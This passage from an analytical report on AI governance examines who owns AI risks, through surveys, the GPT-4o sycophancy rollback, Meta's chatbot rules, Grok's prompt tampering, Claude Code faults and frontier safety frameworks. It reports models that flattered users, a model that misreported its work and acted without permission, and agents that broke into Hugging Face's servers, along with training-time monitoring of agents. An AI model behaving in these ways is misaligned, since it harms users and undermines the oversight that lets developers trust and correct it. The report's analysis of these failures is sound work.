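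Committees are common, but estimates of how common vary. In the same survey, 39% of respondents reported having an AI governance committee. The research company Gartner surveyed 1,808 people in 2024 and found that 55% of their organisations had an AI board. The Responsible AI Index 2025 found that 33% of 418 Australian organisations had a risk or governance committee. The differences may come from who answered and what each survey counted as a committee.

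Only a quarter of the organisations in the Australian index had clearly assigned roles for AI responsibility, yet 77% thought they were able to design and build AI responsibly. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 52% rated themselves capable without having assigned those roles.

In BSI's 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, 31% of chief executives said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk (*The rise of AI accountability*, 2026). BSI sells AI certification and training, so it benefits if companies worry about gaps in their governance. It nevertheless reports little evidence that any one arrangement, whether a chief AI officer, a committee or ownership by business units, prevents failures better than the others.

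All these surveys rely on what people say about their own organisations. None tested whether the person in charge had the power to stop a system, or knew they were in charge.

### After the committee says yes

Some committees lack the formal authority to reject an AI deployment, and Spink and Davis warn that these may become symbolic and add bureaucracy without improving decisions. A bank's lending team could overrule such a committee while everyone else at the bank assumes that it would have stopped a dangerous product. An advisory group does less harm if its role is clear. The drug company AstraZeneca has an AI Resolution Board that approves high-risk uses and a separate consultancy service that advises staff. The Australian Tax Office at first relied on its existing risk and strategy committees, then added a data and analytics committee to strengthen its oversight of AI.

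A committee with real authority may still approve the assistant on condition that "the business" monitors it, without naming anyone. Surveys suggest that follow-up is less common than approval. BSI cites a survey of 911 IT leaders and business users by the media company Foundry, in which 53% reported a formal approval process for AI and 47% had formal measures of success. In BSI's own survey, 47% used formal governance processes and 35% formally assessed how their systems performed. The gap is wider in the AI Company Data Initiative's dataset on 3,000 companies, where 40% had oversight by a board or committee but 12% had policies on human oversight of AI systems.

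Monitoring also takes more work than it looks from a line in the minutes. Suppose 1 memo in 200 contains a serious error. Someone who carefully checks 20 memos a month has about a 10% chance of finding an error in a given month (1 − 0.995²⁰). To have a 95% chance, they would need to check about 600 a month. Unless the head of lending has been given staff for this, a promise to monitor will achieve little.

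The supplier then changes the product. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), an official survey, found that third parties had supplied a third of the AI uses at financial firms. The Federal Reserve notes that a supplier may withhold the code, data or methods behind its model, but still expects sound practice to include validation and continued monitoring. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may also revisit its privacy review when the model or its provider changes. The bank can do this only if the right person learns of the change. The supplier's 30-day notice goes to the purchasing manager, who has no reason to know that the validators' test on 300 loans is now out of date. Sending the notice to the validators as well and repeating the test would fix this and take little work.

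### When several companies share the risk

Even if the bank's departments told each other everything, they would still lack information that other companies hold. For example, the supplier might have built the assistant on an AI developer's model and connected it to a third company's tool for looking up business accounts.

| Company | What it knows | What it can't easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | Which tools and data the supplier connects to the model |
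| Assistant's supplier | The assistant's instructions, tools and test results | How the developer trained the model, and how loan officers use the memos |
| Tool supplier | Where the accounts come from and when their format changes | What the assistant does with them |
| Bank | Its borrowers, loan officers and losses | Changes to the model, the assistant or the tool |

The tool supplier adds a field for "total income", which includes one-off government grants, and explains this in its release notes. The assistant starts using the new field, and its memos overstate what some borrowers earn in a normal year. The model works as before and the field is correct. The assistant's supplier doesn't notice the problem because its tests check only that the figures in a memo match the data, and the bank may not find out until the loans go bad.

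In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe this kind of fragmentation in the European Union's AI Act as a "many-hands problem". The Act gives separate duties to companies that provide general-purpose models, companies that provide AI systems, and deployers, who use the systems. One practical advantage of this division is that a model developer can prevent a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than each of its customers could. But the developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting.

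According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act relies too much on companies passing information down the chain. The information may arrive late or lack detail, and a deployer may also need technical means to monitor or override an agent. Tool suppliers are the hardest case, because they often count as neither model providers nor system providers. The Act relies mainly on contracts to get their cooperation, but the bank in the example has no contract with the tool supplier.

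A change of use can move duties from one company to another. Suppose an Irish bank buys the assistant for company loans, then starts using it to judge the creditworthiness of individuals, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The bank then legally becomes the system's provider. Under an amendment that the EU adopted in June 2026, the original supplier must share technical documents and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. Cautious suppliers could put such a sentence in every contract, which would leave customers who ignore it with a provider's duties but less help. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

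Gardhouse and colleagues propose, as a first step, that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool information that companies already report under the AI Act. This could reveal patterns that no single company can see. But the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 and would be unlikely to notice a new field in an accounting tool.

England's health service took a more local approach in the 2010s with two safety standards for health IT, DCB0129 and DCB0160. The manufacturer and the hospital that deploys the system must each keep a log of hazards and appoint a clinician to oversee safety. The hospital therefore has to consider how the product will work with its own staff and equipment, even if the manufacturer has already judged it safe. A company further up the supply chain, such as a tool supplier, may still have no clinician overseeing safety.

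### Too many reviews

Many people who work with these processes have the opposite complaint. Mills and colleagues, of Boston Consulting Group, argue that companies often put every AI request through the same slow process. Risk, legal, security, engineering and business staff review the same submission and often reach different conclusions. Some teams give up on good ideas, while others avoid the process and use AI without permission, so the bank's register won't list their systems.

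They propose sorting requests into four tiers by risk, by novelty, and by whether the company already has suitable safeguards:

- Teams could start common, low-risk uses without waiting for approval, as long as they follow standard practices and the company records the project. An assistant that summarises internal meetings would qualify. This tier might cover at least 75% of requests.
- Reviewers would quickly check uses with higher but familiar risks, which might make up as much as 20%.
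- Experts from several departments would examine high or novel risks together, in 5% to 15% of cases. The lending assistant belongs here.
- The company would prohibit uses with unacceptable risks.

The consultants estimated these percentages and give no survey data to support them, but the case for sorting doesn't depend on the exact figures. Suppose a bank receives 400 requests a year and six reviewers each spend five hours on every one. If 300 requests no longer need review, each reviewer can spend 20 hours on every remaining request in the same total time.

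The danger is that requests will be sorted into the wrong tier. If 2% of those 300 requests belong in a higher tier, six risky systems a year will start without any review, and the sorting relies on answers from teams that want a quick approval. Small extensions are a particular problem. Mills and colleagues would give a quick check to a customer-service chatbot that moves to a new product line and also begins to draft call summaries. A quick check is reasonable for one such extension, but a long series of them could add up, as the changes to the 737 did.

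Some duplication is also useful. When security and legal staff disagree about a request, the cause may be a risk that falls between their areas, and removing the second review would hide it. For a meeting summariser, though, duplicate reviews are mostly a waste of time. Letting its users adopt it without review might even make ownership clearer, since they could not point to a list of approvals if something went wrong.

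## What happened when AI products passed their reviews and went wrong?

Organisations that buy AI, such as the bank with its lending assistant, depend on the developer having reviewed the model first. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI put an update of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, through its usual checks and released it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

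OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May, lists the checks and their results. It also reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples from users, including a reply that endorsed someone's decision to stop taking medication.

### The checks before launch

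| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, using sets of test questions | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent a lot of time with it | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
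| A/B tests | How a small group of real users rated and used the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and has people attack the model to find weaknesses. It runs those checks only on potentially frontier models and risky new features, so an update to ChatGPT's personality may not have gone through them.

None of the four checks in the table measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly tested for dangers posed by the user, but here the user was the person at risk. OpenAI did have tests for deception and for hallucination (stating false things as fact), but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

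The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against this fault. People often like flattery, so a larger test would only have measured that preference more precisely. The update had also introduced training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests used the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would therefore tend to pass. Relying on users' ratings for both training and testing creates the same problem as having every reviewer read the same design document.

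### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model for launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

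OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also worsened the problem in some conversations, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the existing signals score a flattering answer 3 points below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 1.2 points. The frank answer still scores 1.8 points higher after one change and 0.6 points higher after two, but after all three the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although testing each change alone would not have shown the reversal.

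If that is what happened, the fault was an interaction risk. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said the update had launched with a system message (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) that had unintended effects.

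The company tested the combined model as well as its parts, but did not measure sycophancy, the behaviour that turned out to matter. A test for it at that stage might have caught the problem, whether one change or several caused it.

### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already said they should not be sycophantic. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on a sycophancy test was already under way, and that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

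The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the candidate too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

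Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but they leave very different impressions of the launch decision. A manager told that a model feels slightly off knows much less than one told that it praises users too much.

OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about the update, but it had done well in offline evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI launched it, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it. Four employees told the newspaper that users of this version, which employees called HH, were also more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison says the biggest failure was that the company let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its expert testers.

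### The rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system message to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

But the earlier version was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. A test that compared each version only with the one before might therefore have understated the problem, much as reviewing only the changed parts did for the 737 MAX.

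The same investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. An update that was available for a few days cannot account for all of those cases, and the reporting does not establish how many sycophancy caused. It does show a gap in the company's monitoring. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had. But OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

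### Did later releases change?

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, improve its other tests, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

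By August 2025 OpenAI was measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the improvement on a similar test is weaker evidence than the results from real users. The card's section on sycophancy gives no score that would have stopped the launch.

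OpenAI said in May that its release process lacked research on emotional reliance, but it launched GPT-5 in August without a finished test for it. The company later tested the August model, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 51% of answers in the emotional reliance test, and 27% in the test on delusions, psychosis and mania, complied with OpenAI's policies. An update on 3 October raised these figures to 98% and 93%.

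These percentages exaggerate both the original problem and the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around situations that its existing models handled badly. Almost any other model would do better on questions chosen because the old one answered them badly. Even so, the company had released a model in August without a test for a danger it had written about in May.

Users complained that the safer model was colder. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

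The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch came in September 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release in October. The model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor, but it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, attributes the comparison with the predecessor to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

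In April 2025, a poor result on deception would not normally have blocked a launch directly. The cancellation is what we would expect if OpenAI had kept its promise. But that summer OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, which gave it a separate and more urgent reason to worry about models that exceed their authority. It is unclear from the reports who made the decision and whether a fixed threshold required it.

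Reviews can still miss some behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit grew over several model generations without a sudden drop in any test score. It was harmless, and no one would delay a release over a single mention, but a more serious habit could grow just as gradually.

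### An unowned risk or a bad decision?

In the GPT-4o episode, sycophancy may have been a risk that nobody owned. OpenAI had a written rule against it, researchers working on related problems, and a team that noticed something wrong, but none of this had led to a test that could block the launch. The Model Behavior team knew most about the problem but evidently could not stop the release, while those with the power to do so were paying close attention to how often users came back. Georgetown Law asks who was accountable for authorising the update, and OpenAI does not say in its account.

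But OpenAI also describes an actual decision, in which somebody weighed the testers' doubts against the numbers and chose the numbers. On this reading, the review process did its most important job by putting an objection in front of a person or group with the power to act on it, who then judged it badly.

The published evidence supports the second reading more directly, because the company admits that it considered the testers' concerns and made the wrong choice. The first reading is an inference from what was missing in the months before. Both can be true, since whoever approved the launch may not have owned the risk. A risk owner for sycophancy would have had reason to demand a test long before April, and the decision-maker would then have had test results to consider alongside the testers' concerns.

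The right fix depends on whether the main problem was judgement or ownership. If it was judgement, OpenAI needed a decision-maker who took expert doubts more seriously, which is roughly what its reforms promise. If it was ownership, OpenAI also needed a named person to look after the risk between launches. The reforms add duties to the review process but don't name that person.

OpenAI's account cannot settle this because it uses "we" throughout. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley was overseeing the update but do not identify who made the final decision. Outsiders would need to know who made it, whether the decision-maker had seen the Slack discussion, and whether anyone had both a duty to manage sycophancy and the authority to delay a launch over it. Thompson's excuse of ignorance would be much weaker for a decision-maker who had read the discussion.

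OpenAI's account is reliable on some points, including that the company had no release test for sycophancy and that it launched despite its testers' doubts, because companies rarely invent facts like these about themselves. The explanation of the training is less certain, since OpenAI published it within a week of the rollback and called it an early assessment. Outsiders couldn't check it without the reward signals and the weights given to them.

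### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Legal, public policy and engineering staff at Meta, including its chief ethicist, reportedly approved rules that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The rules were in an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which recorded the approvals and set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should accept when they built and trained the company's AI products. Reuters obtained the document in August 2025, and Global News carried its report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

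Meta's rules for its AI chatbots dealt with the subject explicitly, giving sample answers and distinguishing acceptable ones from unacceptable ones, so the subject had not been overlooked. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz says that Meta was using the rules to train its model.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said the passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Horwitz adds that, according to the company, senior policy staff never meant to authorise such conversations. That is possible, because the document ran to more than 200 pages and a lawyer or an engineer may have read only the part that concerned them. The approvals would then resemble QinetiQ's signature on reports it had not read. But the explanation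 is hard to accept in full, because somebody wrote the examples and the reasons for allowing them, and three departments approved the document.

Knowing who approved the document and how its drafts changed would help to decide between these explanations. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US senator Josh Hawley (2025) demanded every version of the document and said that Congress intended to find out who had approved it.

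Court documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico suggest that some of Meta's safety staff had seen a related danger much earlier. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters report, says that in January 2024 the head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to a product that would create under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. In March, one employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the AI group's leaders had refused and said the decision was that of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

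If the employee was right, someone at the very top of the company made the decision about this risk, and the safety staff did what review is supposed to make them do. But the published documents include no messages by Zuckerberg, and some record him as wanting to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and to block adults from romantic characters under 18. Meta accuses the state of selecting documents to create a false picture. The messages also concern product decisions in early 2024, so they do not show that Zuckerberg approved, or even saw, the passages that Reuters found.

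In both cases, the safety staff had already raised the danger and the rules already covered it, so a longer checklist would not have helped. Someone with authority needed to take the objections seriously.

### A change to Grok that skipped review

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt (its standing instructions), and that the change directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that someone had "circumvented" its review process for such changes, and reports that the company reversed the change.

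On this account, no reviewer misjudged the change, because none saw it. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have people monitor its answers around the clock. If an employee could change the prompt without approval, as the second promise suggests, the review was only a procedure that people were supposed to follow, not strictly a gate.

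VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* notes that xAI did not say who made the change or how it got past review. One of Grok's replies blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who edited its instructions.

According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for controversial behaviour by Grok in February. So the company had known for about three months that someone could alter Grok without permission when it happened again. A risk owner with enough authority should have prevented further unauthorised changes after the first incident. xAI may have tried and failed, but there is no sign of that in its short statement.

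### Three faults in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed account of a less serious failure. Users had been complaining for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software, was performing worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before answering. Users had complained of long waits, some so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting made the model slightly less capable and much faster for most tasks. Anthropic accepted that loss and told users about the change, but many preferred better answers, and it restored the higher setting on 7 April. The company had the relevant information from its review but misjudged what its customers wanted.

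The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The program should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn too. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive.

The bug arose from the interaction between the way Claude Code manages a conversation, the interface through which it calls the model, and the model's extended reasoning. It got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

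Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. So a reviewer may need both to see the neighbouring parts of a system and to have the skill to use that information. The company already knew about this bug, which was the only one tested, and its account does not include how many false alarms the models would raise on sound code.

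On 16 April, after several weeks of testing had found no problem, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in its final answer. During its investigation, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance. It removed the instruction on 20 April. The reviewers had tested for the right kind of fault, a loss of coding ability, but had run too few tests to find it.

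The three changes also affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Someone responsible for only one of the changes would have had trouble explaining complaints caused by the other two.

Anthropic promised to run broad tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more employees use the exact version customers get. It also planned to give its automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. These measures suit the second and third faults well, but the company could not have learned from broader tests alone how much speed its customers would give up for better answers.

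### The cases by type of failure

GPT-4o and Claude Code each appear more than once in the table because several things went wrong in each case. These cases were also much better documented than the others, and Meta and Grok might have more entries with fuller accounts.

| Failure | Cases | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing slice: no check adequately covered the fault | GPT-4o had no release test for sycophancy; Claude Code's word limit passed too narrow a set of tests | Whether a sycophancy test would have stopped GPT-4o, given that the previous version was sycophantic too |
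| Interaction: the fault arose from parts in combination | GPT-4o's training changes; Claude Code's memory bug | Whether several changes caused GPT-4o's sycophancy or mainly the weight on user feedback |
| Discounted warning: someone noticed a problem, but others gave it too little weight | GPT-4o's expert testers | How much the people who approved the launch knew |
| Approved harm: approvers accepted the behaviour that caused the trouble | Meta's rules on chatbots and children; in a far milder form, Claude Code's lower effort setting | Whether Meta's approvers had read and understood the passages |
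| Bypassed gate: the change never went through the required review | Grok's instructions | Who made the change, and why it was still possible after February |

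## Who owns the risk under frontier developers' frameworks and the law?

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update did not make clear who approved the launch. Developers are more open about who handles the most severe risks, such as a model helping people build biological weapons. Their frontier safety frameworks set out who assesses a model, who advises, who decides whether to release it and who oversees that decision. Laws in the European Union and California now require such documents. Most of the frameworks identify a decision-maker, but few identify a person who must manage a particular risk after the model is released.

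### OpenAI's advisers and decision-makers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, staff test it in these areas and compile a Capabilities Report. A model reaches the "High" level in an area if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could create a new kind of threat. At either level, the company also needs a Safeguards Report, which includes an assessment of the residual risk.

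Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to release the model and accepts any residual risk. This person may act without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them.

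The group is therefore an adviser, even though it judges most of the evidence. The chief executive comes closest to being a risk owner, with the power to stop a release and a duty to fund the safeguards. But the chief executive accepts the residual risk before the release, and the framework gives no individual the duty to watch that risk afterwards. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are failing, but it does not name anyone who must look for that evidence. The leaders whose plans the group assesses also appoint its members, which could discourage blunt advice, although the board can still step in.

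The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and some agents that only its staff use. It also covers a major new feature if it makes the earlier reports out of date, which helps with approvals that no longer match the product. Smaller updates, such as the one to GPT-4o, are covered only if they are unexpectedly capable.

### Responsibility assigned to legal entities

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under Californian and EU law. It said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026).

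Section 6 of the new framework, on the "allocation of responsibility for risk management", makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The section doesn't name any person or job title, and refers readers to the older framework's appendix on decision-making for more detail.

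By contrast, the next section lists who may propose changes to the document, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. A reader still cannot tell which of these executives must manage the risk of cyberattacks.

Assigning responsibility to a legal entity lets a regulator know which company to question or fine, and the entity stays in place when executives leave. The weakness of this approach, which Rydon's contract for Grenfell Tower shared, is that a company cannot notice a warning unless one of its employees does.

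The two frameworks also cover different risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework and said it would handle that risk through its Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The newer framework includes "harmful manipulation", one of four risks that the EU's Code singles out. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. But the appendix on decision-making gives the Safety Advisory Group only the tracked categories to assess, and these do not include manipulation. OpenAI Ireland answers to EU regulators for this risk, but it is unclear who assesses the risk and reports it to the chief executive. The published document is a summary, so the full version of the framework for the EU may settle this.

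### After the Hugging Face breach

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and only a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were still in testing, so a release gate could not have stopped them.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It was also holding back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that the models would behave well. These expensive delays are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders can stop work over a risk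 when they choose to.

OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring of models in training. Before the breach, it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The new system sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

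Alerting three teams at once recreates the conditions of the bystander experiments. The 30-minute rule reduces the risk that each team will wait for another to act, because it makes a pause the normal response to doubt. But someone still has to stop the run, and OpenAI's public description does not assign that job to one team, although its internal procedures may.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had rated so highly. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. It had announced the rewrite, but no new version appears to have come out by the start of December 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, does describe safeguards for each stage of a model's life, beginning with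 isolated environments during research.

Frameworks that assign work to particular roles also depend on those roles still existing after a reorganisation. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They could find weaknesses that employees have missed or would hesitate to report. However, they don't own the risk, because OpenAI is still responsible for running the models and paying for repairs.

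### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fourth update since a complete rewrite in February. The company's main assessment is now a Risk Report, which covers all its public models and some that only its staff use. In it, Anthropic examines each kind of threat, assesses the overall risk, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

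Anthropic's specialists draft the report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and people outside the company usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any plans that depend on it. They pass their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. These two bodies normally only receive the report, but they must approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway.

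The Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest thing to a named risk owner in either company's framework. The officer approves relevant decisions on development and release, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. The officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, which makes ownership a little less clear because the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

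A larger difficulty is that the officer is responsible for "the implementation of this policy", not for the risk itself. Somebody could follow every step and still approve a dangerous model. The yearly outside review has the same limit, because it concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic (2026) records several lapses found in its first year under the policy, which were also mainly procedural. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. This narrower idea of accountability is common in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes accountability as oversight that encourages companies to carry out their policies adequately.

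The overall risk assessment is the policy's best protection against risks that no single specialist covers, because it requires someone to consider the threats together. But the policy covers it in one sentence and gives no method for combining the separate assessments. An author could meet the requirement by writing a paragraph that says the risk from each threat is low, without analyzing how the threats interact.

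Another weakness is that Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a report published on 1 January covers models released by 2 December, a model released on 3 December might not appear in an overall assessment until the next report on 1 July, about seven months later. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. That requirement would not necessarily apply to a model that is only slightly more capable but has access to many more tools.

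Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, examined the February rewrite in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They welcome the Risk Reports, partly because the reports cover models that the public can't use. But they warn that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of the public version. The policy required an outside review only in the unusual case where a model could automate much of AI research and the public report omitted important information. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, which partly answers the objection.

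Version 3.4 allows several outside reviewers to divide a report according to their expertise, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. A biologist might read the part on weapons while a computer scientist reads the part on AI systems that sabotage their developers' work. Each would understand their part better than a generalist could. But if neither reads the whole report, the outside review will have the same gaps as the internal one. Anthropic can avoid this by asking one reviewer to read everything.

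### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that four other large developers published in 2025 follow a similar pattern, usually in less detail.

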